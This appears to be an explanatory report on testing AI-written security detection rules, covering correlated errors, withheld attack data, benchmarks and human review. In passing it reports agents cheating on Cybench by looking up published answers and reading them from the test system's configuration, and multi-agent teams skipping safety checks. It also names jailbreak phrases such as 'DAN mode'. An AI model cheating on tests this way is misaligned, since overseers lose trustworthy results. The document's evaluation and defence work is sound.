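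A trial by NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike can be used to compare a textual review with real attacks. One agent attacked a test network, and others wrote rules from the recorded telemetry. The companies then ran eight new attacks of the same general kind. Two systems had produced 46 rules that matched the original recording, but only 15 detected any of the new attacks.

Thirteen of the 15 rules also raised no false alarms on a limited amount of benign traffic. An independent reviewer then checked whether each rule described the attacker's behaviour, combined several signals and avoided names specific to the test network, and only three rules met all the criteria. The other ten had detected new attacks without a false alarm, but the reviewer may have been right to reject them, because a rule tied to one network's names could fail elsewhere. NVIDIA tested only one scenario, so the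 results don't show which rules would work on another network. This kind of reviewer is most useful after the attacks have run, when it can look for weaknesses they did not expose.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on one million more.

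The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so such tests that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for these mistakes. The shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

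In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs produced using different combinations of AI agent, model and programming language. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected. Many of these failures occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

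Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how authors who never communicate can fail together. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible authors whose program fails on input *x*, a measure of how difficult that input is. If two authors work independently, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

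`probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ`

The first term is what we would expect if the two authors' failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the hard inputs cause extra joint failures, even though neither author has influenced the other.

The same reasoning applies to a rule's author and its tester. Suppose each gets 30 percent of attacks wrong on average, and half of the attacks are harder than the rest.

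| Error rate on easy and hard attacks | Both wrong | Tester wrong when the author is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 9% | 30% |
| 10% and 50% | 13% | 43% |
| 0% and 60% | 18% | 60% |

The malicious document that launches mshta.exe is a hard case of this kind, and a second agent is likely to repeat the first agent's mistake about the parent process.

When the author and the tester are both wrong, the fault stays hidden if their errors agree. If they use different wrong field names, however, the test fails and somebody investigates. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models' errors agree on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another with 349 models, the rate was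 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they may still leave fewer faulty rules. But a team cannot assume that a second strong model will catch most of the first one's errors. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

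These percentages do not apply to detection rules because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers. The formula still suggests that, for hard questions about what Windows records, a team should put its effort into running the attack and reading the log, which is a better check than asking another model.

### Agents in teams check less

Dividing the work can also reduce the amount of checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

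With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about five with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a model's results on one task did not predict how a team of the same model would do on another.

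Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest that the gap arose because teams less often ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although the link was weaker in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

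The experiments used only Claude models and did not involve detection rules. But a pipeline with an author, a tester and a reviewer divides responsibility in a similar way. The author may leave it to the tester to catch missing PowerShell coverage, while the tester checks only the attacks on its list and the reviewer checks only the wording. Then none of them would check whether the rule detects the technique on the company's own computers.

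A team could make one agent answerable for that question and write the requirement down. This conflicts with separate permissions, though, because the responsible agent in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment could change any file. In a detection pipeline, that agent could instead be allowed to block a rule and demand another test, but not to edit the rule or the tests. Srinivasan and colleagues did not try this, so it is uncertain whether an agent that can only block would check as thoroughly.

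## Testing on attack data withheld from the author

An author and a tester that run on different models can still share a false belief about an attack. A recording of the attack does not depend on what either believes, so a team can test the rule on recordings instead. The test is strongest when the author has not seen the recordings and someone else has labelled them.

### Independent labels and unseen data

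A test can have independent labels without unseen data, or unseen data without independent labels:

| | The author has seen the data | The author has not seen the data |
|---|---|---|
| The author decides what counts as an attack | The agent writes synthetic events and labels them | The agent runs its rule on new logs and judges the alerts itself |
| Someone else decides | The agent studies attacks that experts labelled, then writes a rule for them | Experts run the finished rule on labelled attacks that are new to the agent |

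Independent labels reveal when the agent has misunderstood the attack. If the agent believes that some malware used schtasks.exe, but the person who ran it recorded that it used PowerShell, the agent's rule misses a labelled attack. Testing on data the agent hasn't seen also reveals when a rule depends on accidental details. For example, a rule that searches for the task name "mysc" detects the APT3 command the agent based it on, but probably no other attack.

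The email-security company Abnormal tests rules on new data without independent human labels. *How Abnormal Taught AI Agents To Write Detectors* (Kamdar, Moore and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that starts from an attack reported by a customer. The agent first tests its rule on the known attack messages and a random sample of ordinary email. If the rule succeeds, Abnormal runs it on a much larger share of the customer's email, and a language model labels every message that the rule flags. This can reveal false positives missing from the small sample. However, if the labelling model uses the same criteria for malicious email as the agent, it will confirm the agent's mistakes. Only flagged messages are labelled, so attacks that the rule misses stay hidden.

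### Dividing recordings between the author and the test

A team with a collection of recorded attacks has to decide which ones the author may see. The test result depends on which recorded attacks the team keeps together when it divides the collection.

| Kept together on one side | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Single events | Whether the rule detects more events from attacks the author has seen |
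| All recordings of one method, such as WMI | Whether the rule detects a method the author has not seen |
| All recordings of one campaign, a series of attacks by the same group | Whether the rule depends on one group's file names, servers or habits |
| All recordings from one source, such as a laboratory or company | Whether the rule depends on one organisation's logging and naming |
| All recordings before a certain date | Whether the rule detects later attacks, as it will have to in use |

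In an invented example, a team has recorded 12 variants of scheduled task creation. Three use schtasks.exe, three use PowerShell, three use WMI and three call the Windows API directly. Each variant has its own task name and appears in 20 events, for a total of 240.

Suppose a script randomly assigns 192 events to the author and withholds the other 48. The author then receives about 16 of each variant's 20 events. A variant stays hidden only if all 20 of its events fall among the 48, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion, so the author will almost certainly see examples of every variant.

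The next table compares two rules that an agent might write from its share. The first lists the task names the agent saw, and the second has one condition for each method it saw.

| What the team withholds | Variants the author sees | Detected by the list of task names | Detected by one condition per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 random events | All 12 | 48 of 48 events | 48 of 48 events |
| One variant of each method | 8, covering all four methods | 0 of 4 variants | 4 of 4 variants |
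| All three WMI variants | 9, covering three methods | 0 of 3 variants | 0 of 3 variants |

Both rules get a perfect score on the random split, although an attacker could evade the first by choosing a new task name. Withholding whole variants makes the first rule fail, and withholding a whole method makes both fail. A rule that searches for event 4698, the record of the task's creation, could pass all three tests if the machines log that event.

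To test the rules on an unseen method, the team has to deliberately withhold every variant of that method. If it instead withholds four of the 12 variants at random, the author will still see at least one example of every method about 93 percent of the time.

The number of events also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a rule nearly always detects either all of a variant's events or none of them. If four withheld variants contain 80 events, detecting all 80 is closer to four independent detections than to 80. By the same calculation as for Rules Farmer, 80 independent detections would put the rule's miss rate below 3.7 percent, but four only put it below 53 percent.

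With so few variants, the team can withhold each method in turn. It withholds the schtasks.exe variants, has a fresh session of the agent write a rule from the rest, and tests that rule on the withheld variants. It then repeats this for each of the other three methods. The average over the four runs estimates how well the agent writes rules for methods it has not seen, but not how well any one rule works. If the agent then writes a final rule from all 12 variants, the team has no withheld variants left to test it on.

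Harmless data also needs to be withheld carefully. If one installer runs on a thousand computers, a random split by event puts its events in both the data the agent sees and the withheld data, and the agent can write the rule to exclude the installer by name. Withholding all data from some computers or departments gives a better estimate of how the rule will handle software the agent has not seen.

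### A split by proportion and a set of "unseen" attacks

In *GenTI*, Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) split a collection of more than 150,000 network detection rules and 50,000 file-scanning rules into 80 percent for training a language model, 10 percent for tuning it and 10 percent for testing it. They stratified the split so that each part had the same mix of rule sources, ATT&CK techniques and severity levels. The test is therefore representative of the collection, but the model has trained on rules for the same techniques that the test covers.

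A separate test used recorded network traffic from a public malware website. The baseline detected about 45 percent of the attacks that Hadi and colleagues call unseen, and the fully trained system detected 87.4 percent. False positives fell from about 8.5 to 2.3 percent. Another passage gives the final detection rate as 88.4 percent.

The traffic was separate from the training rules, but the attacks in it may not have been new to the model. Public rule writers track the same malware, so the training collection may have included rules for it. Hadi and colleagues do not describe a check for this. Training on rules published before a certain date and testing on malware that first appeared after it would remove most of the doubt. That date should also fall after the end of the underlying model's training data.

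### Sublime Security's test of ADÉ

Most email attacks come in large numbers, which makes it easier to measure how well a rule generalizes beyond the example that prompted it. Sublime Security, an email-security company, measured this for its agent ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer) in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's knowledge base, gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked for a new rule.

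Bertiger and colleagues ran the agent's rule and the human rule on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime for analysis over 14 days. Experts had labelled the relevant emails as malicious or harmless. The researchers list 18 human rules and give separate results for 11 of them. The totals below are the sums of those results, so an email counts twice if two rules flagged it.

| Target of the rule | ADÉ: true positives | ADÉ: false positives | Human: true positives | Human: false positives |
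|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 35 | 0 | 1,557 | 1 |
| Scam phone numbers in PDF files | 31 | 0 | 756 | 9 |
| Fake voicemail notices | 6 | 0 | 304 | 40 |
| Scripts in SVG images inside attached emails | 239 | 0 | 276 | 0 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 116 | 16 | 33 | 2 |
| Six other targets | 313 | 0 | 419 | 14 |
| All 11 | 740 | 16 | 3,345 | 66 |

Precision was about 98 percent for both sets of rules, but the agent's rules found 22 percent as many malicious emails as the human rules. Two targets, business fraud and scam phone numbers, account for 86 percent of the difference. The agent's rules came close to the human rules on several other targets. Its Coinbase rule found more than three times as many attacks as the human rule, but that rule also produced all 16 of the agent's false positives.

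ADÉ checks each new rule against the email it started from. The fake-voicemail rule that found six emails and the SVG rule that found 239 would both pass that check. Only testing on the wider collection reveals that one of them is narrow. For example, a rule that ADÉ wrote for scripts in SVG images requires the recipient's address to appear inside the attached email, so an attacker can evade it by leaving the address out. The human rule for the same attack does not have this condition.

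The difference was not visible in the rules themselves either. Bertiger and colleagues calculated a brittleness score from each rule's text. The score rises when a rule relies on exact domains or addresses and falls when it relies on behaviour. ADÉ's rules and the human-written rules both averaged about 69 out of 100. ADÉ's fake-voicemail rule scored as slightly less brittle than the human one, even though the human rule found 50 times as many attacks.

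The study's main accuracy score similarly doesn't measure how many attacks a rule finds. It averages the share of flagged emails that are malicious with the share that are malicious and found by no other Sublime rule. The agent's fake-voicemail rule scores 0.917 after flagging six emails, while the human rule scores 0.826 after flagging 304.

Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair to the agent. The human authors wanted to catch a broad kind of behaviour and worked from a large body of data, while ADÉ had one email. The researchers also chose human rules that were likely to match something in the collection. The totals show how much a single example can leave out, and that the agent's own check could not detect this, but they do not show that agents write narrower rules than people would from the same material.

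It is also unclear how much the test withheld from ADÉ. ADÉ searches past emails while it revises a rule, and Bertiger and colleagues do not say whether they kept those emails separate from the 45,000. They did withhold the human-written rule, but Sublime publishes its rules, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them.

A cleaner test would be cheap, since each of the 11 rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 in model use. A team could run several fresh sessions, each starting from a different email for the same attack, with access to the test emails blocked. It would then learn whether ADÉ always writes narrow rules for fake voicemail notices or was given an unrepresentative example.

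### CTI-REALM has independent labels but visible logs

CTI-REALM, the Microsoft benchmark described earlier, reverses Abnormal's arrangement. Its researchers label the attacks, so an agent cannot relabel a failure, but the agent can query the same logs the benchmark uses to score its rule.

Those logs come from 12 sources, each with one to three days of attack events mixed with harmless activity. For every task, Chakraborty and colleagues wrote patterns that identify the attack's events. The benchmark runs the agent's final query, compares each returned row with the patterns and calculates an F1 score. A language model, GPT-5-Mini, grades the Sigma version of the rule, which the benchmark does not run, on its format and how precisely it is targeted. Chakraborty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between these grades and human ones on 20 examples.

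Scores have risen since March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.637. In a later update, Chakraborty and colleagues reported scores between 0.624 and 0.685 for the top three models, all versions of Claude. The new top score must belong to an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, the model they added. In July 2026, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reported 72.1 percent for a system that coordinates several agents, but gave no details of the test.

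With 50 tasks, small differences in score could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.562 to 0.712, which includes the score of Mythos Preview. All of these results measure how well an agent finds and describes an attack in logs it can search. This skill is useful because analysts do the same when they investigate a break-in, but the results do not measure how often the rule will detect future attacks.

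Independent labels can also have faults, as one task shows. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to detect jobs scheduled with `at`, a Linux command that runs a program at a set time. The task description mentioned shell commands piped to `at`, meaning that `at` receives them directly from another program's output. The agent searched the logs and found three variants: piped commands, commands read from a file and commands launched through a helper program. Its query covered all three and returned ten events, but the F1 score was only 0.35.

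The published answer for this task mentions only piped commands, so the benchmark may have counted the other two variants as false positives, although a company would want to know about them. The agent's query also matched every use of `at`, including harmless ones, so some of the low score may be deserved. Someone would have to read the ten events to find out.

Chakraborty and colleagues could use the benchmark to test rules on unseen data by recording two variants of each attack. The agent would write its rule from the first recording, and the benchmark would score the rule on the second. The trial by NVIDIA and CrowdStrike used a similar method, and most of the rules that matched its original recording detected none of the new attacks.

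Other organisations can also supply labels. In November 2026 the security company GreyNoise launched an index of 46 AI models on 145 problems in network detection, file detection and attack investigation. GreyNoise runs each model's rule on recorded data and compares the result with labels from its own sensor network, which more than 100,000 defenders already use. Users are likely to notice and report mistakes in labels they rely on in their daily work, which gives those labels an advantage over ones made for a benchmark.

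### From every test passed to no attack detected

Maiorano's study of rules for malicious chatbot prompts, published in June 2026, directly compares a restating test with a test on withheld attacks. To generate the rules, an attack simulator sends 17 fixed prompts, or probes, to a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. When a probe gets past the chatbot's defences, a program looks up the probe's category in a library of 23 templates and fills in a rule. The program does not copy the probe's text, so the rule depends on what the template's author thought such attacks look like.

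Maiorano first tested 15 rules, seven for chatbots and eight for websites, each on a log line built from the rule's own first keyword. All 15 raised an alert. Maiorano calls this test self-referential and uses it only to confirm that the testing program works. The chatbot rules for malicious instructions, however, detected none of the AdvBench prompts, which the template's author had not seen.

The templates searched for phrases such as "DAN mode" and "developer mode", which are typical of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions). AdvBench prompts contain no such phrases because they ask for harmful help directly, in ordinary language. The test on the rule's own keyword could not have revealed this mismatch.

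Maiorano added 19 terms, such as "phishing" and "identity theft", and patterns that pair a verb like "write" with an object like "malware". The new rules detected 30 of the 50 AdvBench prompts when a simple program compared the text, but only 15 in the live SIEM, because the SIEM was case-sensitive and did not accept the word-boundary symbol.

The live rules did worse on HarmBench, the collection that had not prompted the revision, partly because it includes subjects, such as chemical weapons, that no template covered. Two of 26 harmless prompts triggered an alert, but Maiorano had chosen prompts that were easy to confuse with attacks, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

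The eight website rules had no withheld attacks because Maiorano knew of no suitable public collection. The translation had broken the rules in the live SIEM, so they matched nothing and produced a seemingly perfect result of no alerts on 50 harmless requests. Maiorano found the cause and reports it as a defect, which a few withheld attacks would have revealed immediately.

### How withheld data wears out

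Publishing recordings lets other people repeat a test, but it also makes the recordings available as training material for language models. Chakraborty and colleagues' instructions for running CTI-REALM explain that its logs, tasks and correct answers are free to download. The training data of any model trained after their release may therefore include the answers. There is no evidence that this explains the rise from 0.637 to 0.721, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can easily rule it out.

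An agent with access to the internet can also look up answers during the test. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* cites a finding by the security company Dreadnode that more than a third of all passes on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, involved cheating. The cheating occurred with nearly every model in the study. Agents searched for published accounts of the attacks, probed the testing system and read answers from its configuration data. A team that withholds recordings should therefore block the agent's access to the network and to the computer that holds the recordings.

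Each time the author learns a result from the private recordings and revises the rule, some information about the withheld attacks enters the rule, so the recordings become less useful as a test. Abnormal's method deliberately uses test results to revise the rule. Kamdar and colleagues describe the false positives from the wider test as training data for the next version, and the agent repeats the cycle several times. This is a sensible way to improve a rule, but after the first revision, the same email no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the rule's precision. The company would need email from other customers or later weeks to get one.

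Reusing the withheld set can mislead the team even if the agent learns only a total score. Suppose the set contains 20 attacks and a rule has a true recall of 50 percent. The chance that it detects 15 or more is about 2 percent. If the agent submits 50 different rules of this quality, with independent results, the chance that at least one detects 15 or more is about 65 percent. If one does, the agent keeps it, and the team reports a recall of at least 75 percent instead of 50 percent.

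Revisions of one rule usually resemble each other, so luck alone would have less effect than this. But if the answer names the attacks the rule missed, the agent can add a condition for each one and reach 20 of 20 within 20 revisions.

### Giving the author less information

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent only whether each rule passed or failed. Suppose a rule passes if it detects at least 18 of the 20 withheld attacks, and the team stops at the first pass. Until then, the agent learns only that each rule failed, not which attacks it missed, so it can't fit its next rule to those attacks. The chance that a bad rule passes by luck is then at most the chance for one attempt times the number of attempts.

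| The rule's real recall | Chance of passing in one attempt | Highest possible chance in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 35% |

A strict pass mark gives good protection against rules that miss half of all attacks, even after ten attempts, but much less against rules that miss 30 percent. The team therefore also has to limit the number of attempts. It should record how many the agent used, because a pass on the first attempt is better evidence than a pass on the tenth.

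Withholding the attack data makes a failed rule harder to fix, because a fail result alone does not show whether the agent should correct a field name or cover another method. A team can reduce this problem by using two sets of recordings. The agent gets detailed results on one set while it works, and only a pass or fail on the other when it has finished.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed a more flexible method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), where "holdout" means withheld data. Applied to detection rules, it would work as follows:

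1. A program calculates the rule's recall on the attacks that the agent can see and on the withheld ones.
2. If the two figures are close, the program returns the first. The agent could have calculated it anyway, so it learns only that the rule also works on the withheld attacks.
3. If they differ by more than a set amount, the program returns the second figure with a small random error added.
4. Each answer of this second kind uses up part of a budget. When the budget is gone, the team retires the withheld set.

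The random errors prevent the agent from working out how any single withheld example affected the answer. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time in the long run. Ordinary reuse of the withheld data made a classifier appear over 60 percent accurate, while their method kept the estimate close to 50 percent.

Their theory assumes many examples drawn independently from one population, and their experiment used thousands. A detection team may have only 20 withheld attacks. Each attack would then change recall by five percentage points, and an error large enough to hide that change would make the reported recall nearly useless. The method suits harmless data better because a company has millions of ordinary events. However, a thousand events from one installer are not independent and count as little more than one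 example.

### Replacing the recordings

Most teams will do better to replace the withheld attacks regularly with new incidents. An incident that happens after the agent has finished a rule cannot have influenced that rule, and if it is also newer than the model's training data, the model cannot have been trained on reports of it. Investigators who reconstruct the attack from several kinds of evidence can also label it without relying on the rule.

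Most companies have too few incidents to test every rule this way. They can exchange recordings with other companies, or ask someone outside the rule-writing process to run new variants of the attacks. Hiding laboratory recordings from the agent doesn't change the logging settings they were made with, so the team should compare those settings with the ones on its own computers.

Once the agent has seen old recordings, the team can move them to the visible set, where they serve as regression tests and as examples of what earlier rules missed. In the example with 12 variants, the team might withhold WMI first, learn that the rule misses it and let the agent study those recordings. The revised rule will then detect WMI, but its score on the three WMI variants no longer measures whether it can detect a method the agent hasn't seen, so the team needs a thirteenth recording to test that.

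## What human spot checks can find

A person who knows the company can check how its computers log events and which software its staff install, often with one search. Recordings made elsewhere do not show either. Google's agent asks a user to approve each draft rule, but approval adds little if the user only reads the rule and sees that its test passed.

### Four things to examine

A reviewer could check the example rule for scheduled tasks like this:

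| Question | How to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the test event come from? | Trace it to a real machine and time, or to the script that ran the attack | The agent wrote the event after writing the rule |
| Which forms of the attack did the tests leave out? | Compare the tests with the ATT&CK entry for the technique | Every test uses schtasks.exe |
| Do the company's logs contain the fields? | Search last week's process events and count those with a command line | The field is empty, or many computers send no events |
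| What ordinary activity would match? | Run the rule on a month of past logs and group the matches by parent program | Most matches come from an installer |

The third check has to cover which computers send logs as well as which fields the logs contain. Mitropoulos, in *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, recalls an analyst who spent hours searching web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs never contain. He also describes a client who blamed his team for missing activity on systems whose logs the client had never forwarded. If only 50 of a company's 2,000 computers send logs, every event the reviewer opens may have a command line, but the rule cannot detect anything on the other 1,950.

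The choice of logs matters for the fourth check. *The Real Reason You Won't Hand the Work to AI*, from the security company Huntress, describes a model that studied a compromised mailbox and proposed a rule based on a Microsoft 365 application identifier. The identifier was rare in that organisation, but it belonged to the Outlook desktop program and appeared in legitimate activity at more than 17 percent of Huntress's customers. The same search across all customers found a different identifier, which appeared in only three organisations and was used only to rewrite inbox rules. Huntress built a rule on that identifier, and it has produced two true positives and no false positives so far. A company that has only its own logs can at least search every department instead of one.

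The rule's author can help the reviewer by listing the assumptions the rule depends on. Palantir's *alerting detection strategy framework*, a template for documenting rules, has a section for blind spots and assumptions, such as the assumption that the system records process events. The reviewer can test each entry, but an agent will not list an assumption it has not identified.

### Writing down the expected evidence first

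Before opening the rule or the agent's explanation, the reviewer should read the threat report and write down what the attack would leave in the company's logs. For the APT3 command, the reviewer might list a process event for schtasks.exe with `/create` in the command line, and event 4698 for the new task. The reviewer might also note that an attacker who used PowerShell would leave no schtasks.exe process. The reviewer then opens the rule and investigates every difference between it and the notes.

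The order matters because people tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's suggestions on questions where the model had low confidence. When the suggestion was wrong, 61 percent adopted it. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts shifted their estimates towards an AI system's output whether or not this improved accuracy, and did so more strongly under time pressure.

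*First Impressions* (2026) tested the effect of order directly, using AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries most influenced people who read them before the reviews, and often changed nothing for people who read them afterwards. None of these experiments involved detection rules, but writing the note first takes only a few minutes.

### Where AI-written rules differ from human ones

*AVDA*, a Microsoft study (Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues, 2026), suggests where those minutes will be most useful. Language models recreated 92 rules that Microsoft already used, working from a description of each. The study tested 21 model configurations with three ways of working, which produced 5,796 rules. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared each one with the human-written rule on ten yes-or-no criteria. The right-hand column of the table covers only agents on two of the five platforms, where they could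 look up the tables and fields in the logs.

| Does the generated rule … | All rules | Agents with field lookup |
|---|---|---|
| target the same technique? | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| have valid syntax? | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| use the correct data source? | 31.7% | 45.7% |
| check for the same key signals? | 30.8% | 18.8% |
| have equivalent logic? | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| use the correct tables and fields? | 17.6% | 21.4% |
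| have the same or stronger exclusions? | 8.9% | 3.6% |

Reviewers will therefore rarely find errors by checking that the technique is right and the query is valid, so their time is better spent on fields and exclusions. Bulut and colleagues attribute the missing exclusions partly to unwritten knowledge, such as which server is a harmless scanner. An agent can't look that up, but a reviewer who works with the network may know it.

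Nobody ran the rules, so the low figures don't show how often they fail. A rule that differs from the human one may still detect the attack. The human exclusions could also be too broad, like the one for system accounts in Roth's rule. The results pool weak and strong OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally scored higher. The drop in the last row may have little to do with field lookup, because human rules on one of the two platforms averaged 986 lines and were probably harder to reproduce.

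Bulut and colleagues also asked security practitioners to rate 22 generated rules by how much work each would need to match the human version. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with an automatic score that combined GPT-4.1's answers with measures of text similarity. With only 22 rules, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the researchers used the same 22 to help choose the score's weights. The agreement suggests that the score roughly tracks editing effort, but it doesn't show that high-scoring rules detect attacks, because both the ratings and the score were based on comparison with the human version. A team can't use this score to decide which new rules to review, since a new rule has no human version to compare it with.

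### How many faults reviewers notice

In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten practitioners and researchers judged AI-written rules for the network monitor Snort. Only 37.5 percent of the verdicts were favourable. One reviewer noticed that a rule watched port 22 although the service ran on port 2222. Another found a rule whose alert message described an attack on SSH, a remote-login protocol, but whose conditions searched for file-sharing traffic. Several warned that rules were general enough to match normal activity.

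Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that experienced reviewers cope better with large networks. The four with at least three years' experience rejected the rules in 11 of 16 verdicts, or 69 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for the whole group. That difference is too small to confirm their conclusion. The researchers did not run attacks to check which verdicts were right, so the study shows what reviewers object to but doesn't measure how many faults they miss.

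Two experiments measured how often people missed faults in ordinary code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on short Python tasks. Some of the agent's programs contained a planted fault but passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the misses that had a rating.

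In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program should have subtracted refunds from a bill but ignored them. Testing a cancelled charge could not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund could, because the balance should have been zero and was not. A reviewer who reruns an agent's schtasks.exe test is doing the same kind of generic check as a participant who reran the supplied example.

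Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested the kind of judgement a reviewer makes about a test's expected result. They showed 86 programmers short Python functions with AI-written assertions (statements of what must be true of a function's output). The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49 percent of the wrong ones as wrong. If reviewers judged a set of rules with the same accuracy, and 30 percent of the rules were faulty, they would reject 26 percent of the sound rules, and by the earlier formula about 23 percent of the rules they approved would be faulty.

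Explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) likewise found that written AI reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions about tutoring. AI reviews may have a related effect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones. The reviewer should therefore reach a provisional verdict before reading the agent's explanation of why the rule works.

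### How many rules to check

If 5 percent of a large set of rules are faulty, a random rule is sound with probability 0.95. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one faulty rule is:

`1 − 0.95ⁿ`

The probability of finding at least one fault reaches 95 percent at 59 checks, by the same formula as the bound for Rules Farmer's consecutive detections. If reviewers notice only half of the faults they review, each check exposes a fault with probability 0.025, and the team needs 119 checks for the same probability. The last column uses the 39 percent rate from Dissanayake and colleagues' Python tasks as an illustration.

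| Share of rules that are faulty | Reviewers notice every fault | Half | 39 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 151 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 759 |

Smaller sets need fewer checks. If five of exactly 100 rules are faulty, 45 checks are enough with perfect reviewers.

These numbers of checks give a good chance of finding one fault, but not all of them. If 50 of 1,000 rules are faulty, 59 random checks will find about three of them, and the other 47 or so will stay in use. The team can use a sample to judge whether the whole set needs more work. A clean sample is weaker evidence if reviewers miss faults. Finding no faults in 59 checks puts the fault rate below about 5 percent if reviewers notice every fault, but only below about 10 percent if they notice half.

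*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, shows how to run such a spot check. Language models decided which studies to include, and an engineer who was not an author then judged random samples without seeing the models' decisions. The engineer's decisions matched the models' on 91.4 percent of 322 titles and abstracts and 80.1 percent of 186 full texts. For detection rules, the reviewer could use the threat report and the company's logs to decide which events should raise an alert before seeing which ones the rule matched.

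### Random and risk-based selection

A team can find more faults with the same effort by checking the riskiest rules first. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 rules have passed only tests on synthetic events, and 15 percent of those are faulty, compared with 2.5 percent of the other 800.

| How the team spends 59 checks | Faulty rules it can expect to meet |
|---|---|
| All at random | 3.0 |
| All on the 200 riskier rules | 8.9 |
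| 40 on the riskier rules, 19 on the rest | 6.5 |

The second plan finds three times as many faults as the first but gives no information about the other 800 rules, so the team would not find out if it had misjudged which rules are risky. The third plan offers some protection against this, although 19 clean checks would only show that the fault rate among the 800 is below about 15 percent.

When choosing which rules to check, the team could consider where the tests came from, how much damage a missed attack would do, whether the agent has used the log source before, and how long the rule is. In Bulut and colleagues' study, generated rules were most similar to human-written ones on a platform where the human-written rules averaged 60 lines, and least similar on one where they averaged 139. Length is only a rough guide, because similarity was lower on a platform averaging 64 lines than on one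 averaging 93.

The team should still check some rules at random and keep those results separate from the results for rules chosen for their risk. Combining the two would make the whole set of rules look more faulty than it is.

### Planting faulty rules

When a reviewer reports no faults, there may have been none, or the reviewer may have missed them. The team can test for this by including rules it knows to be faulty. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI advice in general and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. The paper offers a procedure but no experiment showing how well it works.

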